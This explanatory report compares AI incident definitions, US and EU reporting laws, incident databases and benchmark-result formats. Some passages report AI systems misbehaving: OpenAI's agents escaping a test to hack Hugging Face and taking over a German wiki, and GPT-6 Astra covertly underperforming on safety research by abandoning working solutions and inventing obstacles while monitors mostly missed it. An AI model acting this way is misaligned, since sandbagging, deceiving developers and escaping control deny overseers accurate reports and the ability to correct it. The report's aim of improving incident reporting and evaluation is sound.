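The OECD distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards by whether harm occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, certain legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss.

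These categories are broad. Health includes mental health, and property includes money and an organisation's reputation. Almost any flaw in a widely used model could plausibly lead to one of these harms, so two firms could apply the definition of a hazard in good faith and report very different numbers. The OECD also lets each country decide what counts as "serious", because it wanted definitions that countries with different laws could all use.

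The recommended form followed a year later. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 candidate criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others that they considered essential. Only seven of the resulting 29 are mandatory:

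- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, from hazard to disaster
- the type of harm

In the OECD's reporting framework, the date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the company behind it are all optional. A report can therefore be complete without identifying the AI system, whereas a drug side-effect report is invalid without a suspect drug. The OECD wanted anyone to be able to report, and members of the public often can't tell which model an app uses. But if two firms filled in only the mandatory fields, an analyst might not be able to tell whether they were describing the same model, or even the same event.

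The form measures exposure only roughly, through an optional question about how widely the system is deployed. The four levels range from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries, so a system with five million users in 20 countries and one with a billion users would both be at the top level.

The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* explains that the organisation invited national authorities to test the form and planned to accept public submissions to its monitor. No country appears to have made the form compulsory. Perset and colleagues wanted countries to agree on a format before setting up reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes later would be costly. California and New York have since passed laws that list four items of their own.

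### What the law counts as an incident

The table compares the OECD's terms with the legal ones.

| Term | What it covers | Does it include events without harm? |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident (OECD) | An AI system led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | No |
| Serious AI incident (OECD) | A death, or serious harm of the same kinds | No |
| AI hazard (OECD) | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident | Yes |
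| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | A death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | No, though a breach of rights may do no visible damage |
| Critical safety incident (California and New York) | Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Only the deception category |

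California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which a model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same definition and the same four categories of incident.

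The laws differ more in who must report, to whom and how soon.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office |
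| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | 72 hours after they have reason to believe an incident has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York has the same 24-hour deadline as California for reporting imminent risks of death or serious injury, and those reports go to a suitable authority, such as the police.

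California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A 2023 Chinese regulation requires companies to report illegal content from generative AI, yet another kind of event, to the government, according to Wei and Heim.

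*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) reports that the European Parliament adopted amendments to the AI Act in June 2026. Most systems on the Act's main list of high-risk uses now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The duty to report incidents with high-risk systems probably has little practical effect on these systems before then. The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change, and the AI Office's powers to enforce those rules began on 2 August 2026.

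Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the policy publication Transformer on 4 December 2026, describes three major proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so state definitions could remain in use beside any federal one. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for some harms their models cause. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries both hold companies responsible and help them learn, because a company that fears a penalty has a reason not to report incidents.

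### How developers have applied the definitions

In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the hack fell below the reporting threshold of SB 53, the state's AI safety law. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but the state's loss-of-control category requires a death or injury. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

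In Europe, OpenAI filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and there was no obvious serious harm to property. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed in 2025, states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and this may have encouraged the company to file.

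A count of serious incidents will make OpenAI look worse than a rival that doesn't also report doubtful cases. The Commission also doesn't seem to have learned from the reports how many events there were. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for the number of recent incidents and where they had affected the EU.

### Two events from late 2026

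Whether an event counts as an AI incident can depend on the definition used. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. The technology site Futurism reported that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

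On 4 November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which harmed nobody outside the company.

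The table applies each rule to both events. No official has published a ruling on either, so the entries are readings of the definitions.

| Rule | Binance theft | OpenAI's finding |
|---|---|---|
| OECD form | Serious incident; anyone may report it | Hazard; anyone may report it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Probably no report | No report |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Possibly a report by the developer of the model behind the tool, for serious harm to property | No report, but perhaps a near miss in OpenAI's own records |
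| California | Arguable: the model's developer, for harm from a catastrophic risk | Arguable: OpenAI, for a model that deceived its developer |
| New York | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

The theft fits the OECD's definition if the tool helped the hackers get the money. A reporter could describe the tool as a contributing factor or choose the option for intentional misuse. If the hackers could have succeeded without the tool, a stricter coder might decide that AI did not lead to the loss and leave the theft out.

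Binance knows the most about what happened, but the AI laws mainly place duties on other companies. The EU's rule for high-risk systems would apply to Binance only if it had provided such a system, and an internal tool probably isn't one. If the tool ran on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the model's developer would have to decide whether the model had led to serious harm to property. The developer might first have to learn from Binance how the hackers had used the model.

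In California, the loss is well above $1 billion. However, the hackers may have directed the tool, in which case it did not necessarily act without human oversight. The law does not specify whether a thief's supervision counts as human oversight. It is also unclear whether a hijacked model has "evaded" its user's control. The model's developer would have to settle both questions before deciding whether to report.

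Financial regulation might cover the theft more easily. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report serious failures of their computer systems. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists its thresholds, which include a loss above €100,000 and more than 100,000 clients affected. If the Act applied to the parts of Binance that the hackers attacked, a financial regulator would have a record of the theft, but someone counting AI incidents might not look there.

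OpenAI's finding is a hazard under the OECD's definition if worse safety research could plausibly lead to a more dangerous model later. It is not a serious incident under the AI Act, because nobody was harmed. According to Hennis, the code of practice goes further than the Act and has developers consider near misses when they identify risks and review their safety frameworks. But OpenAI could reasonably argue that the finding was not a near miss, since the company did not narrowly avoid any particular accident.

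California's deception category seems closest, but it has several conditions:

- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. Inventing obstacles probably qualifies.
- It must have done so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Here the model damaged the research, and the monitors' failure to notice may have been only a consequence.
- The behaviour must have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. Staff had seen it in the model's work, although OpenAI then measured it in a controlled comparison.
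- It must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a matter of opinion.

Gomez and colleagues identify this as the only trigger in the California and EU definitions that clearly doesn't require confirmed harm. The trigger's other conditions still leave the developer a lot of discretion. Outsiders can't check how a developer used that discretion, because California exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies.

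### Databases built from the news

Because companies' reports are mostly confidential, researchers rely on public databases. The Responsible AI Collaborative's AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors decide which to include. The OECD's monitor automatically searches news outlets, chosen partly by web traffic, and sorts the events it finds. Wei and Heim report that most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. They think these databases lack the support they need from companies and governments to be a good source of safety lessons. Eight of the nine industries they studied, including aviation, medicines and nuclear power, have reporting systems beyond independent databases.

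News coverage affects which events get counted. A $6.3 billion theft is likely to make the news wherever it happens, but a dangerous answer that a filter blocked is not. OpenAI's finding became public only because OpenAI published it. Growing press interest in AI, or in one company, can also raise the count, as it can for reports of drug side effects. The AI Incident Database also accepts alleged harms, as Gomez and colleagues note, so a count can include events that did not happen as described.

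Duplicates are likely to be a problem too. Several outlets covered the Binance theft, and an article about the job interviews might not mention the AI tool. An analyst combining the two databases would need to recognise that the articles described one event, but the databases, the state laws and the AI Act have no common event number. Merging duplicate reports is better than deleting the extra ones, because each may contain different facts. Wei and Heim cite a study of wildlife collisions with aircraft in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in an FAA database and added information to another 7% that came from other sources.

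It can also be unclear what counts as one incident. Gomez and colleagues report that users of the chatbot Grok created about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. A day at that rate would produce about 160,000 images. A database could record this as one incident, one per victim, or one per image.

People can classify the same events differently, as Jiao and colleagues' two coders did with incidents involving children. The AI Incident Database uses two classification schemes, one with 70 criteria and the other with 18. The studies of airline and accident coders suggest that agreement will be lower on the finer categories.

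Language models can speed up the sorting of incident reports and may make it more consistent. They can also translate between schemes, for example by matching "a chatbot told him to stop his medication" to the OECD's category of physical harm. But they can only work with what someone wrote down. If a newspaper reports that a customer fell ill after following advice from a chatbot on a pharmacy's website, a language model can't recover details the article left out.

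| A language model could work out from the article | Nobody could work out from the article |
|---|---|
| The type of harm | Which model the chatbot used, and which version |
| The industry | What instructions and filters the pharmacy had added |
| Who was affected | Whether the chatbot could see the customer's medical records |
| The kind of AI system | How many customers asked similar questions and came to no harm |

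If the form has no option for "unknown", the language model may fill these fields with a plausible guess, and a later analyst will be unable to tell the guess from a fact. Jang's coding of driverless-car crashes had a similar weakness where the crash narratives did not mention airbags.

### Which incidents should go further?

Gomez and colleagues tried to design a better rule for deciding which incidents deserve international attention. They drew on rules from public health, finance and other fields, and arranged eight criteria in sequence:

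1. Did AI help to cause the event, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Do existing legal exemptions, such as those for military AI, apply?
3. Did the model help with a mass-casualty weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the event goes further whether or not anyone has been harmed.
4. Does the event share a cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a cluster.
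5. Is the harm of a recognised type, and is it severe?
6. Does containing it require international cooperation?
7. Has it caused permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The criteria determine whether to escalate the event, send an alert, or do nothing further. The researchers tried them on ten incidents, escalated five, sent alerts for two and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

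An assessor applying these criteria would probably escalate the Binance theft if they accepted that AI had helped to cause it, since the loss was severe and crossed borders. OpenAI's finding resembles one of the ten cases, in which an autonomous agent pursued aims that conflicted with people's wishes. That case received an alert.

The researchers chose the incidents and applied their own criteria, so the exercise doesn't show whether other people would reach the same decisions. Non-consensual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users were especially difficult cases. Neither scored above 3 out of 5 in any single category of harm, but the researchers escalated both after treating many smaller events as a cluster, which another assessor might not have done.

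Still, clustering related incidents addresses a gap in the laws. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk in terms of "a single incident", so it does not add together smaller harms that share a cause. DORA, in contrast, requires financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause. AI developers would benefit from doing the same across firms.

For harms with no clear start or end, Gomez and colleagues propose that developers track a rate and raise the alarm when it exceeds a set tolerance, as banks do with fraud losses. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models. The researchers point out that the two companies measured different but overlapping problems.

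The companies also used different units of exposure. A problem that occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations would affect about 0.1% of users a week if each had one conversation, but about 1% if each had ten and the risk was the same in every conversation. To compare the two products, an analyst would need a common definition of the problem and the number of conversations per user.

### A minimum record

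*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lists five kinds of information for mandatory incident reports: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. Dixon and Frase intend the list to guide voluntary and citizen reports too. The list is a better basis for comparison than the OECD's seven mandatory fields because it includes technical data.

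Laws in California and New York require a reporting system that collects the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies as one, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. State agencies could ask for more, but the laws don't require a report to state the model's version.

The table combines these lists with some additions. "Inference" marks the parts that do not come from the OECD or the state laws. Most of the additions respond to problems that drug makers, airlines and car companies have already had.

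| Field | Source | Why analysts need it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number shared by all reports of the event | Inference | To merge duplicates |
| Date the event began, and date of discovery | First date: OECD (optional), state laws; second: inference | To match the event to a period of use and see how late reports arrive |
| Who is reporting, and their connection to the system | OECD (mandatory) | To know what the reporter could have seen |
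| Product, version and underlying model | Product and version: OECD (optional); underlying model: inference | To find one fault behind several products |
| Developer and deployer | OECD (optional) | To know who holds the missing details |
| Setting: public, business, internal or test | Internal use: state laws; the rest: inference | To compare similar uses |
| Safeguards, tools and permissions at the time | Inference | To separate the model's behaviour from how the firm set it up |
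| Plain account of the event | OECD (mandatory), state laws | To recode the event if categories change |
| Type and severity of harm, with near misses marked separately | Type and severity: OECD (mandatory); separate near misses: inference | To apply one case definition to every firm |
| AI's role, and confidence that it contributed | Role: OECD (mandatory); confidence: Gomez and colleagues | To include or exclude doubtful cases consistently |
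| Number of similar occurrences with the same cause | Inference, adapted from Gomez and colleagues' clusters | To count events in the same way |
| How the event came to light | Inference | To allow for firms that monitor more closely |

Each field would need a definition and, where possible, a fixed list of answers, including "unknown". The plain account would stay in the record unchanged, as the pathologists' original wording did in eTOX.

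One company can rarely complete the whole record. For the Binance theft, Binance would know what permissions its tool had and how the hackers took it over, while the developer of the underlying model might have the logs and know the exact model version. Each could submit its part under the shared reference number. OpenAI has all the information about its own finding. It could record an internal event with no harm to outsiders, note that staff discovered it and that the monitors mostly missed it, and describe the drop from 16% to 10%.

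### The measure of exposure

Incident reports can't supply the denominator, because most use of an AI system involves no incident. Developers would have to report usage separately, including for periods in which nothing went wrong. A monthly usage report could contain the following, all of which is inference:

- the model and version
- the setting, in the same categories as the incident record
- the number of sessions, with a common rule for when a session ends
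- the hours that agents spent working, including time when no user was present
- the share of sessions that the developer or deployer monitored for incidents

Measuring incidents per session alone would be misleading, because a session can be a single question or a day of unsupervised work. If one firm runs a chatbot and another runs coding agents, their rates may not be comparable even if both use the same definition of an incident.

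| | Chatbot firm | Agent firm |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year | 30 | 10 |
| Sessions | 3 billion | 200 million |
| Average length of a session | 5 minutes | 2 hours |
| Hours of use | 250 million | 400 million |
| Incidents per billion sessions | 10 | 50 |
| Incidents per billion hours | 120 | 25 |

The agent firm's rate is five times as high per session, but the chatbot firm's is almost five times as high per hour. Sessions are the better unit for harms that come from a single answer, such as bad medical advice, and hours are better for harms that become more likely the longer an agent works alone. An analyst should also compare chatbots with chatbots and agents with agents, much as airlines need to compare terrain warnings airport by airport.

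Usage reports would also make a record of no incidents informative. If a firm's agents had worked 30 million monitored hours with no detected incidents, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1 incident per 10 million hours, assuming the hours were independent and the monitors caught every incident. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, so a regulator would also need an estimate of the share of incidents that monitors catch. If monitors caught only a quarter, the upper limit would rise to about 4 per 10 million hours.

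## AI evaluation results

Before releasing a model, developers also test it for failures and dangerous abilities by scoring its answers to a fixed set of questions or tasks, known as a benchmark. Testers know how many questions the model attempted, which gives them the denominator that incident reports lack. The bigger problem with benchmark scores is that two developers can run a benchmark of the same name under very different conditions.

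### How one benchmark produces different scores

| Choice | One developer | Another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test version | Uses every question | Uses a subset |
| Prompt | Shows the model solved examples first | Gives only the question |
| Attempts | Counts the first answer | Counts the best of several |
| Tools | Allows web search | Allows none |
| Effort setting | Lets the model reason at length | Allows only brief reasoning |
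| Scoring rule | Accepts only an exact match | Has another AI model judge the answer |
| Evaluation harness (the software that asks the questions and scores the answers) | Uses a public one | Writes its own |
| Safeguards | Switches filters off, to see what the model could do | Leaves them on, to see what users could get from it |

Even the name of a benchmark can be ambiguous. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The score is for a version called MATH-500, as run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

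The number of attempts can affect a score more than the difference between two models. If a model solves a task 60% of the time, it has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts, but only a 22% chance of solving it all three times. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google measured a similar effect in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy. The best five of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. If one developer published single-try scores and a rival published consistency scores, two equally good models would appear ten or more points apart.

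Harnesses can cause even larger differences. LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, scored 63.7 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another, according to *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). Scores can differ because harnesses can mark multiple-choice answers in different ways. A harness can compare the text the model writes with the correct answer, or it can take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would have written something else. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports gaps of up to 20 percentage points between nominally identical tests.

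Anyone testing an AI agent must also choose a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. Batzner and colleagues looked at results for two Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The Claude Code scaffold cost less than CORE-Agent with both models, but it made one model substantially more accurate and the other less accurate. An analyst therefore can't correct for the scaffold by adding the same number of points to every model's score.

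### The Every Eval Ever format

Every Eval Ever is a common format for benchmark results and a public database of them. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched it in February 2026, according to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. It stores results from other people's harnesses, papers and leaderboards, and is not itself a harness.

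Each record describes one model in one test run. These are the main fields in version 0.2.2:

| Field | Required? | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| schema_version | Yes | The version of the format |
| evaluation_id | Yes | A unique name for the run |
| evaluation_timestamp | No | When the test ran |
| retrieved_timestamp | Yes | When someone created the record |
| source_metadata | Yes | Who reported the result, and whether they developed the model |
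| eval_library | Yes | The harness and its version |
| model_info | Yes | The model and, optionally, the service or software that ran it |
| evaluation_results | Yes | One entry for each score |
| detailed_evaluation_results | No | A link to a file of results for single questions |

Each entry under evaluation_results must include the benchmark's name, the source of its questions, the score, and how to interpret the score, including whether lower is better. A score of 0.31 would be good on a measure of toxic language but poor on a coding test.

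The settings that explain most differences between results go in an optional part of the entry. They include the prompt, the tools, the maximum number of attempts, the limits on time and output, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. The format has no dedicated field for safeguards. It requires contributors to name the harness, but they can enter "unknown" if they don't know it. The two LLaMA results would both be valid records, but an analyst could see that the harnesses differed only if the contributors had named them.

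Every Eval Ever requires few fields because a stricter standard would have excluded most existing results. The FDA could refuse a study submitted without SEND tables, but Every Eval Ever depends on volunteers. Its validation software checks that the required fields are present and of the right type, but not that the optional ones are filled in.

#### Results for single questions

The optional companion file has one line for each question. Each line identifies the run, the model and the question, and gives the question's full text and any reference answers. It also holds the model's answer to a simple question, or the whole exchange, including each tool call, for a longer conversation or an agent's task.

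A line can also include a hash, a short code that software calculates from the question and its reference answer. If lines in two developers' files have the same hash, the developers gave their models the same question, even if they numbered it differently.

With these files, an analyst can apply one scoring rule to every model's answers, much as analysts could apply one speed limit to every flight in the airlines' archive. The analyst can also drop questions that only one developer used, but can't tell how a model would have answered with a different prompt or more time to reason.

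#### How the converters work

Few people would retype their results into a new format, so the project wrote converters for three widely used harnesses: HELM from Stanford University, the LM Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI, and Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute. Volunteers have added converters for public leaderboards.

The Inspect converter reads the harness version, model, start time and scores from different parts of a log file. It cleans up the model's name, so "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini" may become "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18", and it stores a standard error as the uncertainty of a score rather than as a separate score. If the log contains individual questions, it then writes a line for each one. The HELM converter has to combine several files because HELM splits the same information among them.

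The converter for the LM Evaluation Harness gives any question without a numerical score a 0 and marks the answer wrong, which could mislead an analyst. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the harness fails to score ten of the others. The model got 89% of the scored questions right, but a count from the converted file would give 80%. The project's policy elsewhere is to leave unknown values out, which would be safer here too.

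### What the database holds and what it lacks

By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 reporting formats. IBM Research puts the number of results at about 230,000 and estimates that repeating the tests would cost up to $370,000. The cost estimate excludes agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which cost far more.

Batzner and colleagues calculated how often contributors had filled in some of the fields. They gave each of the 31 formats equal weight.

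| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the questions | 96% |
| Identifier for the type of score | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |

Weighting each source equally makes the database look more complete than it is, because the largest sources leave out the most. When every result counts equally, the service that ran the model is missing or unknown for about 99% of results. This matters because the same model can give different answers on different services.

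The database also lacks a fixed list of model names. Its 25 most-tested models include both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. These are probably the same model, and merging them would move it from seventh place to second, three runs ahead of GPT-4. Merging synonyms similarly changed a ranking of SEND findings.

A review of the format in July 2026 listed 79 open comments. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, contributors had entered many different things as the harness when they had not used a standard one, and were unsure how to describe the relationship between the tester and the model. Another comment was that the format doesn't distinguish a benchmark's overall average from the scores that make it up. An analyst who averaged all the scores under one benchmark could therefore count some questions twice.

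A rival format, OpenEval, stores one question per entry, with every model's responses to it and the prompt, settings and scores for each response. OpenEval's *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation* reports more than 225,000 questions and 8 million responses from 64 benchmarks. OpenEval covers far fewer benchmarks than Every Eval Ever, but it always includes the question-level detail that Every Eval Ever makes optional.

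### Which developers supply their own results

Very few results in Every Eval Ever come directly from the companies that built the models. About 71% come from alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, and another 12% from Hugging Face. Three large AI companies are listed as sources: ByteDance (261 results), Google DeepMind (108) and Amazon (16). The ByteDance and Amazon results probably come from coding leaderboards those companies publish, which also rank other firms' models. OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed, although their models are among the most tested.

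Developers publish scores in their own reports and blog posts, but with little detail. Reuel and colleagues compared cases in which a developer and an outside tester reported the same kind of result. The outside testers filled in 16.6% of the fields needed to repeat the test, and the developers filled in none.

Developers may leave settings out of their evaluation results more out of habit than because they consider them commercially sensitive. A temperature or a harness version reveals much less than a compound's structure, which drug companies consider sensitive. Developers also have no regulator that sends incomplete results back.

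### Evaluation Cards and standards for dangerous tests

Evaluation Cards, another EvalEval project, adds information about benchmarks and models to the results in Every Eval Ever. Software gathers this information from existing sources, so developers don't have to fill in another form. It then places each score in a hierarchy of up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, the benchmark itself, a subset of its questions, and the type of score. This lets readers distinguish a score on a benchmark's algebra questions from a score on the whole benchmark.

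For each score, the software shows which settings are missing, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the result, and whether other reports disagree. Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results and found that:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and type of score lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.
- Only one organisation had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
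- Where several organisations had reported the same score, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

The last figure covers a small and probably unusual group, since people are more likely to retest popular models. Still, it suggests that a single report is weak evidence of what another tester would find, and nearly every pair has only one report.

Developers use other standards to decide what to write in their reports. The table compares some of them.

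| Standard | What it covers | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Scores and the settings behind them | Data file |
| OpenEval | Single questions and the models' responses | Data file |
| Evaluation Cards | Scores, benchmarks and models together | Web pages built from data files |
| STREAM (2025) | What a developer should disclose about tests for chemical and biological dangers | Reporting checklist |
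| Audit Cards (2025) | The context of an audit of an AI system | Reporting checklist |

STREAM is the most relevant to dangerous abilities, but it specifies what a report should contain, not a file format. Two developers could follow it fully and still leave an analyst to copy their results out by hand, as the eTOX extractors did. Batzner and colleagues also point out that the EU's AI Act calls for reproducible risk assessments, while developers still lack the basic standards for making results reproducible.

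### When two organisations test the same model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Both relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests could run. Because each company used its own tests, the exercise did not show whether two companies would get the same score from the same test. OpenAI also warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, because each company knew its own models much better than the other's and had different access to the two sets of models.

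National AI institutes have come closer to running the same test. In November 2024, the institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led a joint exercise that tested Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, multilingual ability and whether it made up facts about a text it had been given. Meta had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so every institute could study the same model. The institutes presented the exercise as a pilot for later joint tests.

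Batzner and colleagues did a more direct check. They reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks, converted both their own results and Stanford's official ones to Every Eval Ever, and compared the scores question by question. Most matched, and the exceptions had different causes:

- On one benchmark, none of the questions overlapped. Both sides had used the same recipe, but the data software had changed the order of the rows, so the recipe picked out different examples.
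- On another, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero. In the rerun, the model wrote answers and scored slightly above zero.
- On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched. The researchers attribute the rest to randomness in the models' answers.

The average scores alone would have shown three unexplained gaps. The item-level records showed what differed in each case, though the researchers note that the format can't always show why.

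### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In late 2026 the largest developers began to discuss perplexity, a measure that doesn't depend on test questions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He also proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

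Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is why people also call the loss "log-perplexity". A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

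OpenAI measured its models on a collection of its internal source code, according to Cornelißen's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures. The last column is calculated from them.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
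| A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

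#### Different text and different tokens

The two companies' curves are not on a common scale. OpenAI tested its models on private code that Anthropic doesn't have, so Anthropic almost certainly used different text, and some text is easier for any model to predict.

The companies also divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a file of code equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the file into 1,250 tokens, its loss is 0.80 per token. If the other splits it into 1,450, its loss is 0.69, inside the range where OpenAI expects new abilities to appear. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second company but not the first.

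Batzner and colleagues give a measured example with two older open models, tested on the same Wikipedia text.

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Llama's perplexity is 50% lower than OPT's when measured per token but only 28% lower when measured per word. Both measures use the same total loss for each model, but one divides it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words.

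Developers could solve this by dividing the loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every tokeniser. The LM Evaluation Harness already reports loss per byte. Developers would still need a common text that was not in any of their models' training data. If they published it, it could end up in the training data of later models. A neutral body could keep the text secret and run every company's models on it, much as Lhasa held the drug companies' data, but the companies would have to give it access to their unreleased models.

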